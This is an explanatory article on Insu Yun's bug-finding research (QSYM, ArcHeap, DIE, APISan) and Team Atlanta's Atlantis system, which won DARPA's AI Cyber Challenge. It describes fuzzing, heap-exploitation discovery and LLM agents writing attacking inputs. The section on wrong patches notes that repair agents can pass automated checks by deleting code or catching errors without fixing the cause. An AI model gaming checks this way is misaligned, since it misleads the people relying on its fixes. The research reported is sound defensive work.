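# Insu Yun on automated bug finding, AI-driven patching and the Atlantis system

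## Who is Insu Yun, and which bug-finding methods did Yun help to build?

Insu Yun is a software security researcher at KAIST, a science and technology university in South Korea. Yun builds programs that search other programs for security flaws and, more recently, programs that repair those flaws. Yun was a member of Team Atlanta, which won the AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the contest for systems that find and fix flaws in real software without human help. The team's system, Atlantis, combined large language models with older bug-finding techniques of the kind Yun had been working on for about a decade.

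Yun earned a bachelor's degree in computer science and mathematics from KAIST in 2015 and a doctorate from the Georgia Institute of Technology in 2020. Yun then returned to KAIST, and is now an associate professor there, not yet tenured, and leads the Hacking Lab. Yun has also won major hacking contests. KAIST's *Hacking Lab (윤인수 교수)*, a short profile of the group, lists APISan (2016), QSYM (2018) and ArcHeap (2020) as Yun's representative papers. Yun wrote all three while at Georgia Tech, with co-authors including Taesoo Kim, who later led Team Atlanta. None of them uses a language model, and their results are best read as historical, since the tools they outperformed were those available at the time.

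### Guessing four bytes

A program might read four bytes from a file, join them into one number x, and go wrong only if x equals 0xdeadbeef, which is 3,735,928,559 written in hexadecimal.

Fuzzing looks for such a flaw by brute force, running the program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see which make it fail. Most software doesn't just read four bytes, so somebody usually has to write a harness first, a small program that feeds the fuzzer's bytes to the part under test. Fuzzing also usually requires a sanitizer, because a program that writes one byte past the end of an array may carry on as though nothing had happened. The sanitizer compiles extra checks into the program, which stop it and produce a report when the bad write occurs.

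Only one of the 2^32 possible values of the four bytes triggers the flaw. A fuzzer that guesses at random 10,000 times a second would need about five days on average to find it. With eight bytes, the average would be 58 million years.

Real fuzzers are more efficient than that. AFL, for years the standard one, keeps any input that reaches new code and makes further changes to it. If the program compared its four bytes one at a time, each correct byte would reach a little new code, and AFL could find them in turn with about 256 guesses each. But when the program compares the whole number at once, an input with three correct bytes reaches no more code than an input with none, so AFL can't find the bytes one by one.

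Concolic execution (the word blends "concrete" and "symbolic") gets the answer another way. It runs the program on a real input, say AAAA, but also treats the four bytes as unknowns b₀ to b₃ and keeps track of what the program computes from them. On a processor that stores the lowest byte first, the number is

x = b₀ + 2⁸b₁ + 2¹⁶b₂ + 2²⁴b₃

and the run records that it passed the condition x ≠ 0xdeadbeef. To send the program down the other branch, the engine reverses that condition and gives x = 0xdeadbeef to a constraint solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of equations and inequalities. The solver returns the bytes ef, be, ad, de. One run and one query have replaced four billion guesses.

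Concolic execution is slow because the engine has to express every computation that involves the input in algebra, and a run on a realistic file passes many conditions. In hybrid fuzzing, a fuzzer therefore handles the loose conditions, such as x > 0, at nearly full speed, and a concolic engine handles the tight ones.

### QSYM

By 2018 hybrid fuzzing had done well on small programs written for contests and badly on real software. Yun, the first author of *QSYM*, investigated why with Lee and three other colleagues. To test the usual explanations, the number of paths through a program and the difficulty of solving the conditions, the team timed two widely used engines, KLEE and angr, on a single path with nothing to solve. Even then, bookkeeping made KLEE around 3,000 times slower than the program running on its own, and angr more than 321,000 times slower.

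The slowness came from translating programs into an intermediate representation, a simpler artificial instruction set. A concolic engine needs an algebraic meaning for each instruction it handles, and a 64-bit Intel processor has 1,795 of them. KLEE and angr use translation to avoid most of the work of defining these meanings; KLEE's representation has only 62 instructions. But translation makes programs longer. In angr's version of the contest programs, each original instruction became 4.69 instructions on average. Translation is also slow, so the engines translate one block at a time and store the result. If any instruction in a block uses the input, the engine emulates the whole block. In real programs such as libpng, Yun and colleagues found that only about 30% of the instructions in those blocks needed emulation.

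QSYM does not use the intermediate representation. It runs the program directly on the processor, tracks which values derive from the input, and symbolically executes only the individual instructions that use them. Native and symbolic execution share one process, so switching between them adds no more overhead than an ordinary function call. On the contest programs, QSYM executed about a fifth as many instructions symbolically as Driller, the leading hybrid fuzzer of the time, even after a correction for the inflated instruction count.

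QSYM is fast enough to start every run from the beginning and let the real operating system respond. Older engines saved snapshots of a half-finished run to avoid starting again. A snapshot cannot capture what the operating system is doing, so these engines also had to imitate the operating system. The angr engine imitated 22 of the 337 system calls in the version of Linux used for comparison.

QSYM's other main idea is to give up on being right. Yun and colleagues illustrate the problem with *file*, a utility that works out what kind of file it has been given. One routine checks whether a character ch is printable text, and a later one checks for the byte 0x7f, which opens a Linux executable. A run on the letter A passes the first check, so the engine goes looking for a character with

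0x20 ≤ ch < 0x7f and ch = 0x7f

No input satisfies all the conditions, so a conventional engine stops here. But the program reaches the second check whether or not the first succeeds, so the input doesn't have to meet the first condition. When the full set of conditions has no solution, QSYM solves the last one alone, which here gives ch = 0x7f, and passes the new input to the fuzzer.

Sometimes the earlier condition did matter, and the new input reaches no new code. The fuzzer discards such inputs after running them, which takes little computation. A concolic engine working alone has no such filter and would be overwhelmed by bad guesses. Relying on the fuzzer as a filter also lets QSYM stop recording conditions from code that repeats too often, such as a decompression loop, whose equations a solver was unlikely to solve anyway.

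Yun and colleagues compared QSYM with Driller on 126 programs from an earlier DARPA contest, giving each tool five minutes per program. QSYM covered more new code in 104 of them and Driller in 18. When Driller had thirty minutes and QSYM still had five, QSYM covered more in 98. Driller did better on programs with many nested branches near the start, where snapshots help. These results measure code coverage, which is only a proxy for bugs found.

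The comparison with VUzzer, a fuzzer that uses program analysis to choose its changes, does count bugs. The test set, LAVA-M, is four Linux utilities with planted flaws. QSYM found every listed flaw in three of them and 1,238 of 2,136 in the fourth. Its total was about 14 times VUzzer's. That ratio deserves some suspicion, because LAVA's planted flaws typically sit behind a comparison with a fixed four-byte number. The test therefore closely resembles the toy example above, and a tool with a constraint solver should win it.

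The real programs are better evidence. QSYM found 13 previously unknown bugs in eight of them, including the video software ffmpeg and the image library OpenJPEG, running for three hours on one workstation. Google's OSS-Fuzz service had put many of the same programs through months of fuzzing at a rate of ten trillion inputs a day. One of the bugs was in *file*, in a check on a length field that read "at least 4 or at most 20", which is true of every number. To reach it QSYM had to construct a valid Linux executable containing a particular kind of note, although none of its starting files was an executable. (A conventional code checker turned up the same bug at about the same time, and plain fuzzing could also find the one in the network tool tcpdump, three hours later.)

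QSYM ran only on 64-bit Intel-type processors, could not handle floating-point arithmetic symbolically, and was limited by what its solver could solve. Yun's (2020) doctoral dissertation, *Concolic Execution Tailored for Hybrid Fuzzing*, extended the approach to file systems with a successor called Hybridra, which adds symbolic tracking when the source code is compiled. Hybridra found four new bugs in btrfs, a Linux file system that other fuzzers had already tested heavily. Atlantis also uses concolic execution.

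### ArcHeap

A fuzzer needs a signal that it has succeeded. A crash is enough for ordinary bugs, but memory allocators are a harder case. An allocator gives a program pieces of memory on request and takes them back afterwards. It should at least guarantee that a new piece never overlaps one still in use, and that it writes only to memory it manages. A bug in the program can damage the allocator's records and break these guarantees, which may give an attacker much more than the original bug did. Hackers had been working out ways to do this by hand, one allocator at a time, since at least 2001.

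In 2020 Yun, again as first author, worked with Kapil and Kim to automate the search with a tool named ArcHeap, described in *Automatic Techniques to Systematically Discover New Heap Exploitation Primitives*. ArcHeap generates random sequences of five kinds of action: allocating memory, freeing it, writing to memory that is still allocated, writing to a separate buffer, and making a programming mistake. A sequence may repeat a mistake but may contain only one type, because a real attacker seldom has several different bugs available.

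Completely random sequences would be ineffective. Allocators sort requests by size, and a size drawn evenly from all 2^64 possibilities would fall in the smallest class of the standard Linux allocator with a probability of about 2^-57. ArcHeap first picks a range of sizes and then a size within it, which raises the chance to more than one in four. Most allocators also keep their records, stored as sizes and addresses, at the edges of each piece of memory, and ArcHeap concentrates its writes accordingly. Because these features are common across allocators, the tool needs no knowledge of any particular one.

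ArcHeap recognises a success by checking directly whether the guarantees have been broken. After each allocation, it checks whether the new piece of memory overlaps any other piece in use. It also keeps a duplicate of its own data and updates both copies whenever it makes a legitimate change, so any difference between them means that an improper write has occurred. Both checks are quick, and neither requires a working attack. Yun and colleagues saw no false positives in their evaluation. ArcHeap then tries removing each action from the test and leaves out those that make no difference, which eliminated 84.3% of a test on average.

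ArcHeap found five previously unknown techniques for attacking the standard Linux allocator, and others that worked against seven of ten further allocators. In 24 hours, it found none against the remaining three, Scudo, FreeGuard and Guarder, which were all designed with security in mind. Three of the findings were implementation bugs, in DieHarder, Mesh and the secure mode of Microsoft's mimalloc. The mimalloc developers added ArcHeap's test to their own test suite. Running the tool on successive Linux releases also showed that a cache introduced for speed had made the standard allocator easier to attack.

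QSYM had shown how much a solver can add to random search, but a solver works best on narrow problems and is of little use when the difficulty is knowing which problem to give it. ArcHeap, which uses random search, outperformed its closest rival, HeapHopper, which uses symbolic execution. Given only the type of mistake, the desired effect and a rough class of sizes, ArcHeap rediscovered all eight known techniques in the comparison, while HeapHopper rediscovered three. When both tools received the exact sizes and order of operations, HeapHopper found six and ArcHeap five, but nobody has those details for an undiscovered technique.

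Random search can't show that an allocator is safe. ArcHeap triggered 18 of the standard allocator's 21 internal security checks. Of the three it missed, two require large pieces of memory in an unusually exact relation to one another, and the third concerns a kind of bug outside ArcHeap's scope. Its output is also only a building block, far from a complete attack on a real application.

### Keeping what made a test useful

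Yun is the third of five authors on the JavaScript work, which Soyeon Park led. A JavaScript engine is the part of a web browser that runs the programs embedded in pages. By the late 2010s, the dangerous bugs in these engines were mostly in the optimising compiler, which an engine uses only for code that runs many times with predictable types of data. A random change to a test program usually breaks those conditions, so the test gets no further than the parser.

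*Fuzzing JavaScript Engines with Aspect-preserving Mutation* (Park, Xu and colleagues, 2020) describes DIE, a fuzzer that makes gentler changes to a collection of 14,708 existing tests, some of which demonstrate old vulnerabilities. DIE keeps loops, branches and function definitions. Elsewhere it replaces an expression only with another of the same type, or inserts something new. The approach assumes that a program that exposed one bug is probably similar to a program that exposes another. DIE found one 2019 vulnerability by slightly altering a test for a different vulnerability from 2018.

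DIE found 48 new bugs in the engines of Microsoft Edge, Safari and Chrome. By the time of publication, vendors had fixed 38 and assigned 12 of them official vulnerability numbers. In a side experiment with the protection of program structure turned off, DIE reached slightly more of the code in Edge's engine but found 7 distinct crashes instead of 17. This is a good reason not to judge a fuzzer by coverage alone.

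Errors still stopped 18.88% of the programs that DIE generated, compared with roughly 44% for two rival fuzzers. DIE's results depended heavily on the quality of the starting collection. A later fuzzer by other researchers, described in *BCFuzz Bytecode Driven Fuzzing for JavaScript Engines* (2025), found 1.73 times as many bugs as DIE in 72 hours.

### Learning the rules from the majority

APISan is the oldest of the four and the only one that never runs the program under test. It detects misuse of programming interfaces, the functions through which one piece of software calls on another. These functions come with rules (check the result, release the lock afterwards) that often aren't written down in a form a machine can check. In the 2016 paper *APISAN*, Yun (the first of six authors), Min and colleagues inferred the rules from the code itself. If at least 80% of the code that calls a function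 handles it in a certain way under certain conditions, APISan treats that as correct and flags the exceptions. For example, one function in the encryption library OpenSSL didn't release a block of memory when the preparation of a new key failed, although other code did so in the same situation. The maintainers accepted the team's patch.

APISan examines each function in isolation and follows each loop only once so that this method works on very large programs. Yun and co-authors applied it to 92 million lines of code, including the Linux kernel, OpenSSL, PHP and Python, and found 76 new bugs. They wrote patches for all of them, and developers had confirmed 69 by the time of publication.

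APISan raised many false alarms. QSYM and ArcHeap could test a guess by running code, but a person had to check APISan's reports. One author spent two days reviewing the 445 highest-ranked of 2,876 reports about unchecked results in Linux and found 54 new bugs, or about one for every eight reports. Many of the other reports flagged correct but unusual code. Most programmers use the standard text-comparison function to check whether two strings are equal, so APISan flagged code that used it to put strings in alphabetical order. APISan also missed a lot, particularly when a function had too few callers to form a majority. In OpenSSL, it identified only 37 of 187 matching pairs of functions for allocating and freeing memory.

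One of the 76 bugs was a faulty fix for a possible arithmetic overflow in ext4, a Linux file system. An earlier tool had found the overflow, and a developer had added a check to prevent it. But the check assumed that each item took 20 bytes, and the code then allocated 40 bytes for each. The patch had been in Linux for almost four years.

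## How does Atlantis find and repair flaws, and what was Yun's part?

Before the final, the AI Cyber Challenge held practice rounds on real software with planted flaws. In the last practice round, the organisers hid a back door in Apache Commons Compress, a Java library that reads compressed files. When the altered library opens a gzip file, it reads a timestamp and the original file name from the header. If the timestamp is 1731695077, a second in November 2024, the library runs the file name as a command. In the team's technical report, *ATLANTIS*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2025) use this flaw to explain one component, but it can also illustrate the whole process from source code to repair.

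Atlantis gives each project its own manager program, which compiles the code, locates the harnesses and starts the bug-finding modules. Each project gets a module for its own language, C or Java, and another that handles several languages. The modules run in parallel until the deadline.

Suppose one of them produces a gzip file that sets off the back door. The manager runs the file again in a copy of the organisers' environment to confirm that the failure repeats. If the task concerns a recent change to the code, the manager also checks that the older version doesn't fail. It then compares the call stack, the chain of functions active when the program failed, with those of earlier finds. It drops likely duplicates because they would tie up the repair system. Then it submits the file as a proof of vulnerability and requests a patch.

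The contest also sent teams reports in the style of static-analysis tools, some false, and asked for a verdict on each. Atlantis accepts a report only if one of its own proofs or patches matches it. It submits the proof, the tested patch and any verdict as a bundle, which earned extra points.

### What the language models do

Atlantis still relies mainly on fuzzers to find bugs. By default, the C module uses a custom one based on LibAFL, a toolkit for building fuzzers, which is fast but fragile. If it aborts more than ten times in a 20-minute slot, the module switches to AFL++, a successor to AFL, and then, if necessary, to libFuzzer, the slowest and most stable of the three.

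Language models supply these fuzzers with inputs. One model picks starting inputs from a collection that the team gathered from over 400 open-source projects and sorted into 90 categories. DeepGenerator is an LLM agent, a language model that calls tools in a loop and uses the results to choose its next step. It reads the harness, infers the input format and writes Python scripts that produce inputs. When a fuzzer has found nothing new for two minutes, another component gives a model a recent input and a trace of what the program did with it, and the model returns variations of that input.

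*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a systematic study of the contest whose authors include members of Team Atlanta, found that six of the seven finalists used language models to generate starting inputs. All six had the models write Python scripts, which can keep producing inputs without further queries to the model. In Team Atlanta's ten-minute trials on Java projects, DeepGenerator's inputs raised code coverage by more than 40% in over a fifth of the projects, but the gain was smaller in most.

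Many serious Java flaws involve a call that is dangerous when an attacker controls its arguments, such as one that launches a command or opens a file. Atlantis's Java module lists these calls, discards those that an attacker evidently can't influence, and concentrates on the rest. Reaching the call is often easier than triggering the flaw. On 42 benchmark flaws, with eight hours and more than 100 processor cores per harness, fuzzing reached the dangerous call in 31 cases but triggered the flaw in only 15.

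For the remaining 16, the team gave a language model the source code along the call stack, the bytes of an input that had got that far, and a description of the type of flaw, and the model wrote an attacking input. This worked in 13 cases, six of them with a single query. The team had designed the component after studying these same 16 failures, so the success rate is probably inflated.

In the multi-language module, language models describe the input format in a notation called Testlang, which ordinary code can use to generate inputs. Other agents trace which functions call which, pick out suspect code and write inputs aimed at it. Language models are poor at byte-level arithmetic, so they specify the values the program should receive, and a library called libFDP encodes them as bytes.

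### Concolic execution again

The timestamp in the gzip header presents the same four-byte problem as the QSYM example. A language model that reads the code could copy the number into an input. Atlantis can also solve the problem with concolic execution, and Zhang and colleagues list Atlantis as the only finalist that used this technique.

For Java, the team built a new engine inside GraalVM Espresso, an interpreter for compiled Java code. Alongside each value that depends on the input, the engine stores a formula for that dependence. At the timestamp check, it can solve for the four bytes. At the call that runs the command, it adds the condition that the file name must be "jazze" or end in "/jazze", because the Java sanitizer reports an attack when a command has that name. In a test on another library, Apache Commons Imaging, the engine added about 9.5% to the branch coverage from an hour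 of fuzzing.

Some of this resembles QSYM. The Java engine also records only a few conditions, for example five, from any one place in repetitive code. When it meets an operation it doesn't support, which includes some floating-point arithmetic, it drops the formula and continues with the plain value. But QSYM worked directly on machine instructions, whereas the C engine in Atlantis builds on SymCC, which needs a special build of the program, much as Yun's later Hybridra did. The similarities in method don't establish that Atlantis descends from QSYM.

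### Why run several repair agents?

Yun worked on repair, and his page on Team Atlanta's website, *Insu Yun*, gives his title as "Patch Team Lead". Taesoo Kim led the whole team, although some KAIST publicity names Yun as its co-leader. Sangdon Park's group at POSTECH, another South Korean university, worked on custom language models. *PatchIsland* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on the patching system, has 14 authors, with Wonyoung Kim first and Yun last, so the designs below are the work of a group.

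Before any agent starts on a new flaw, the system tests the proof against its existing patches. If an earlier patch stops the new failure, both failures presumably have the same cause, and the system does no further work on the new one. Counting flaws is partly a matter of judgement, though. In the final, a parser in the networking program shadowsocks-libev could read past the end of its buffer while checking for the word "true". Atlantis had a proof only for this mistake, but its patch also fixed the same mistake in the code for "false" and "null", which the organisers had counted as two more flaws.

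If the flaw is new, several agents may work on it. A computer can test a patch, at least roughly, by compiling the program, rerunning the proof and running the project's own tests, so failed attempts do little harm, and one success is enough. But rerunning the same agent soon stops helping. In trials by Wonyoung Kim and colleagues, most agents had stopped gaining new repairs by the fifth run. Agents with different models and methods are more likely to fail on different flaws, so one may repair a flaw that another can't.

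The other reason is that builds and analysis tools sometimes fail. Some projects don't compile with a particular compiler or setting. The database SQLite merges its source code into one file when it is built, which some analysis tools can't handle. An agent that depends on such a tool may fail where a simpler one succeeds.

Martian divides the job into two stages. The first starts from the crash log and has three tools for finding a name's definition, searching for text and reading part of a file. It identifies the faulty function and writes a repair plan. The second stage begins with a fresh context, so the earlier searches don't clutter it. It can view a function, replace text within it and, in Java, add a missing import. If the patch fails its tests, the results go back to the agent for another attempt. Other agents edit whole files, but the developers gave Martian a narrower scope, partly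 for variety and partly to keep the prompts short.

Prism came out of a problem with MultiRetrieval, an agent that conducts the whole repair in one long conversation, retrieving code, drafting a patch and reading the test results. Sometimes MultiRetrieval ran out of context before it had a valid patch. Prism splits the work among three teams of two agents:

- The evaluation team runs the proof and the tests, and reports on why the last patch failed.
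- The analysis team collects relevant code in a notebook and proposes a strategy.
- The patch team writes the change, and one of its agents reviews it before the next test.

The teams pass on condensed reports and selected code, and repeat the cycle until a patch passes or they reach a limit. This saves context but requires more queries and builds.

Before attempting a patch, Vincent writes down rules that the program should obey. ClaudeLike imitates Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code and can use a read-only helper to look things up. The team also included two existing open-source agents. Aider makes small, direct edits, and SWE-agent works through a bug in many steps.

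Agents that use different model providers run in parallel so that they don't all hit the same usage limit. The system submits the first patch that passes its checks. Each machine runs its agents in a fixed order, starting with those that most often produced correct patches during development, because a simple race would favour fast but unreliable agents.

### A model that only fetches code

The custom model only chooses which code to show to another model. The team had seen that this choice mattered when working on a flaw from the semifinal, in the web server nginx. Aider's patches compiled in 5 of 20 attempts, and in 18 of 20 after the team added the definitions of two data types to the prompt. This result shaped MultiRetrieval and then led the team to try training a model directly to choose code.

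The trainee was Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta. It had four rounds in which to request definitions, after which GPT-4.1 wrote a patch using the code it had gathered. The reward r depended on whether the requests were well formed and whether the patch compiled, preserved the program's functions and removed the flaw. Training compared 12 attempts at the same flaw and gave each attempt an advantage

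A = (r − mean of the 12 rewards) / standard deviation of the 12 rewards

Requests from attempts with a positive advantage became more likely, and those from attempts with a negative one less likely.

Training covered only seven flaws, and the method worked only on C. Taesoo Kim and colleagues also found that the model could lose what it had learned from earlier flaws when it was trained on new ones. Late changes to the contest rules left less time for training and validation, so it's hard to say how much the custom model contributed.

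### The patching tests

The team's microbenchmark used all 34 flaws from the practice round with the gzip back door, 16 in C and 18 in Java. Each agent tried each flaw, and a patch counted as a success if it compiled, stopped the proof from working and passed the available tests. The developers kept improving the agents after seeing these flaws, so they built a second set of 22 flaws in C once the agents were final.

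| Agent | Practice-round flaws | Later flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Vincent | 34 of 34 | 17 of 22 |
| MultiRetrieval | 33 of 34 | 20 of 22 |
| Prism | 33 of 34 | 15 of 21 |
| Martian | 30 of 34 | 6 of 22 |
| ClaudeLike | 27 of 34 | 1 of 4 |
| Aider | 18 of 34 | 3 of 6 |
| SWE-agent | 17 of 34 | 0 of 4 |

(The text of the technical report names Prism as the agent with the perfect score, but the flaw-by-flaw results show that it was Vincent.)

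Successful patches for the practice-round flaws took about 3 to 48 minutes, and only two cost more than $5 in model fees. Prism was generally the slowest and most expensive agent.

Martian's drop from 88% to 27% suggests that the first column is a poor guide to performance on new flaws. In the second column, the results for ClaudeLike, Aider and SWE-agent are not comparable with the others. The second test ran the whole system, which stopped once it had a good patch, so these three agents mostly received the hard cases. Aider fixed one of the two flaws that MultiRetrieval did not fix, and Martian and ClaudeLike each fixed the other. Together, the agents produced a passing patch for all 22 flaws.

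A larger test makes the case for variety look weaker. Wonyoung Kim and colleagues ran the patching system on 92 flaws from the contest's final dataset, and it produced passing patches for 84. The better of two rival finalists' systems did so for 57, although separating the rivals' repair components from the rest of their systems may have put them at a disadvantage. But MultiRetrieval and Prism each reached 84 alone when given five attempts at every flaw. Pooling all the attempts by all five in-house agents gives 87, so variety added at most three repairs to what the best single agent achieved with repeated attempts.

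The ensemble more clearly improves reliability. Technical errors such as failed builds stopped the two rivals on 8.7% and 21.7% of the flaws, but never stopped the full ensemble. During the final, a code-navigation server that Martian needed failed to start, and other agents produced the patches. Having several agents did not help when a broken link in the source code of systemd, a set of core Linux programs, prevented the patching coordinator from starting. Atlantis lost the chance to repair three flaws as a result.

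### When a passing patch is wrong

The right way to repair the gzip back door is to delete it. Deleting code, or catching the error and continuing, is also an easy way to stop almost any other crash. Researchers call a patch "plausible" if it passes the automatic checks, but a plausible patch can leave the cause in place or remove something users need.

One planted flaw in nginx shows how a patch can address the reported error but still leave the server behaving incorrectly. When a web request contained three headers named "Prefer", the server stored the first, freed its memory on reading the second, and freed the same memory again on reading the third. Agents kept proposing to clear the pointer after the first release, which addresses the error in the sanitizer's report. But a request with repeated "Prefer" headers is invalid, so a correct patch also has to end the request and return an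 error. Vincent's list of rules was a response to this case, and for nginx it included a rule on how to handle invalid headers. The rules are a model's inferences, written in plain English, and nothing proves that they are right.

Atlantis guards against bad patches in two ways. The developers wrote the requirements for a patch into the agents' prompts, including those that are hard to check with fixed rules. The system itself then recompiles the program, reruns the proof, and rejects any patch that alters the harness or changes anything other than source code. The agents also run the project's functional tests where these exist, but a patch that removes an untested feature will pass.

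The organisers reviewed patches by hand after the final and accepted 31 of the 42 that Atlantis had submitted. Wonyoung Kim and colleagues also inspected the patches to find out what had gone wrong. One of the 28 patches for flaws that the organisers had planted was incorrect, compared with ten of the 14 for flaws that the organisers had introduced by accident or that were already in the software. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to functional tests, which the organisers had prepared only for the planted flaws. A newly discovered flaw in ordinary software may well lack such a test too.

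## What did the AI Cyber Challenge show about Atlantis?

DARPA announced the AI Cyber Challenge in August 2023, and 42 teams competed for places in the final. At the semifinal a year later, their systems searched five well-known programs in which the organisers had planted flaws: the Linux kernel, SQLite, nginx, and the Java programs Jenkins and Apache Tika. According to *Two-year Recap*, a memoir by a member of the rival team 42-b3yond-6ug (lkmidas, 2025), the teams together found 22 of the 59 planted flaws and patched 15. Seven teams, including Team Atlanta, each won $2 million and a place in the final (Openwall, 2024).

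### A missing value in SQLite

Atlantis also found a flaw in SQLite that nobody had planted. SQLite's text-search module takes some settings as a name followed by a value, such as "case_sensitive 1". The code read the value without checking that there was one. If a user gave only the name, SQLite read one item past the end of the list of settings, which programmers call an off-by-one read.

In another program, this might have exposed whatever lay next in memory. SQLite had filled that memory with zeros, so it read a null pointer and crashed trying to follow it. Team Atlanta remarks in *Autonomously Uncovering and Fixing a Hidden Vulnerability in SQLite3* that human researchers might consider the bug trivial. It earned no points, because the semifinal scored only planted flaws. But no other team found a real flaw there, and Atlantis had a patch within about 15 minutes. The organisers posted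 the bug on SQLite's forum on 6 August 2024 (AIxCC Reporting, 2024, *Crash in FTS5 Module*), and SQLite's developers had a fix the same day.

Google's Big Sleep team, which was developing a language-model agent to look for vulnerabilities, then turned to SQLite as well. Google Project Zero (2024) says Team Atlanta's find inspired this choice, but the agent started from recent changes to SQLite's code rather than from that flaw. One change, related to query planning, led it to a different bug that could make SQLite write to memory before the start of an array. Google's researchers judged this bug exploitable, so it was more serious than the one Atlantis had found.

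### The final and its scoring

The final took place in the summer of 2025 and lasted about 143 hours. It had 48 scored tasks based on 24 open-source projects, from a 16,000-line image library to Wireshark, a network analyser with 4.9 million lines. In 16 tasks, the systems had 12 hours to find flaws anywhere in the code. In the other 32, they had six hours to find flaws introduced by a particular change. Eight tasks contained no planted flaw. The organisers wrote most of the flaws by hand, basing them on old ones, so that a language model couldn't just reproduce the answers from its training data.

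Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. When the round opened, the organisers cut off the teams' access to their own systems, so nobody could restart one that stalled.

The scoring guide from AIxCC (2025) gives up to 2 points for a proof of vulnerability and up to 6 for a patch. Both values fall over the course of a task, in proportion to

τ = 0.5 + (time remaining) / (2 × total time)

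Suppose a system submits a proof and a correct patch halfway through. Then τ is 0.75, the proof earns 1.5 points and the patch earns 4.5. Submitting them as a correct bundle adds half their sum, or 3 points, for a total of 9. A system that submitted the same proof at the same time but couldn't patch the flaw would earn 1.5. A bundle can add up to 4 points, or up to 7 if it also includes a matching static-analysis report from the organisers. An incorrect bundle is penalised by the amount a correct one would have added.

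The organisers then multiplied each task's total by 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the proportion of submissions that were accurate. An accuracy of 90% barely reduced the total, and 50% reduced it by about 6%. To count as correct, a patch had to stop every proof of the flaw that any team had submitted, as well as the organisers' own.

### The results

The points below are those that Zhang and colleagues give after accuracy penalties. The flaw counts and spending come from Taesoo Kim and colleagues.

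| Team | Proofs | Patches | Report verdicts | Bundles | Total score | Flaws found | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 79.6 | 171.0 | 6.0 | 136.2 | 392.8 | 43 | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 52.4 | 100.9 | 1.0 | 65.1 | 219.4 | 28 | $39,600 |
| Theori | 54.3 | 101.6 | 4.9 | 49.8 | 210.7 | 34 | $31,800 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 52.3 | 68.8 | 6.2 | 26.4 | 153.7 | 28 | $75,400 |
| Shellphish | 47.8 | 54.3 | 8.5 | 25.3 | 135.9 | 28 | $57,800 |
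| 42-b3yond-6ug | 70.1 | 14.2 | 9.7 | 11.0 | 105.0 | 41 | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | 1.5 | 4.9 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 1 | $7,800 |

42-b3yond-6ug found nearly as many flaws as Team Atlanta but finished with 105.03 points to Team Atlanta's 392.76. Proofs account for less than 10 points of that gap, and patches and bundles for almost all the rest. 42-b3yond-6ug concluded that it lost most of its patch points because of a bug in its submission software. It lost most of its bundle points as well, because a proof without a patch usually has nothing to be bundled with. Patches alone earned 44% of Team Atlanta's points, which helps explain why the group Yun led mattered so much to the result.

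Taesoo Kim and colleagues count 70 planted flaws, which would mean Atlantis found 61% of them, but Zhang and colleagues count 63. The organisers first announced 70, but the contest's administrator later reviewed the list and settled on 63, according to an editor's note in DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The note gives no reason for removing seven flaws. The number of flaws found by at least one team stayed at 54, so presumably no team had found the seven that were removed. If so, Atlantis found 68% of the planted flaws.

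Atlantis's multi-language module produced 84 of the 118 proofs in the surviving logs that passed the contest's automatic checks. The C module produced 18 and the Java module 15, with one unattributed. Some of the proofs were for the same flaw. Even on C programs, the multi-language module, which Team Atlanta had designed to take fewer risks when building the target software, produced many more proofs than the C module. But the C module also produced 68 duplicates, so some of the difference may be due to which module found a flaw first.

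In the same logs, 41 of 47 patches passed. Five of the six failed patches were for flaws that the Java module had found. The logs are incomplete, and their figures don't include the organisers' later review by hand, after which 31 patches remained.

### What did a flaw cost?

Running Atlantis cost $73,900 for cloud computing and $29,400 for language models, or about $2,400 for each of the 43 flaws it found. Trail of Bits (2025) calculated that Team Atlanta spent $263 per point, compared with $181 for Trail of Bits itself and $151 for Theori, the team's nearest rivals.

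These figures don't show what finding a flaw would cost in ordinary use. The organisers provided the budget and gave no points for saving money, so Team Atlanta designed Atlantis to use as much of it as possible. The $103,300 also covered patching and work on tasks with no planted flaws, but not the two years of development. The organisers supplied the harnesses, and most tasks included a list of changed lines that showed the systems where to look. Running Atlantis on a mature program might cost the same amount and find nothing. Plain fuzzing, which needs no language model, could have found some of the planted flaws.

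DARPA's own figure, an average of about $152 per competition task, sounds much cheaper. Slides from the results ceremony by AIxCC define it as the cost of one success, meaning a proof, a patch, a verdict on a report or a bundle. The seven teams spent $359,000 between them, so there must have been about 2,360 successes. That is far too many for 54 flaws unless the count includes a lot of repeats. (Lacrosse alone submitted more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw.)

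### Staying up for six days

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the stability of the systems accounts for most of the gap in scores. Team Atlanta had a large part in their study. Taesoo Kim directed it, Zhang and several other authors belonged to the team, and a gift from the team paid for part of the research. Yun is not an author, but members of two rival teams and of the company that ran the contest are. The conclusion also does little to flatter Team Atlanta, because it attributes much of the team's lead to crashes in other teams' systems.

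The final had seven phases, and Atlantis scored in all of them. Trail of Bits and Theori kept pace early on, but Trail of Bits almost stopped scoring after the third phase and Theori after the fourth. The most likely cause is a task based on Wireshark. Each of its 47 harnesses took up about 21 gigabytes once compiled, or about a terabyte in total, which could fill the disks of a system that managed its storage carelessly. This explanation is partly guesswork, because teams chose which logs to send to the organisers. Lacrosse's central machine ran out of memory and never recovered.

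Atlantis scored no points on the challenges based on Apache POI, a Java library for Microsoft Office files. Those challenges contained seven of the 23 planted Java flaws. Its components kept sending the routine signals that meant they were running, but the logs record no other activity.

Atlantis skipped patching any file with "fuzz" in its path, on the assumption that it was a harness. Hours before the submission deadline, Team Atlanta noticed that the organisers had put "ossfuzz" in the project names in a test, so the rule could have switched off patching for entire projects. None of the projects in the final had such a name.

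### Was Atlantis technically better?

A low score may reflect an outage or a poor strategy, which Zhang and colleagues could not distinguish from a lack of ability. A high score does show that a system's methods worked. Atlantis had the best results for proofs in C, for patches and for bundles. Theori did best on proofs in Java, and 42-b3yond-6ug did best at judging static-analysis reports, of which Atlantis accepted two false ones. Theori lost 16.3 points for inaccurate submissions and would otherwise have finished second.

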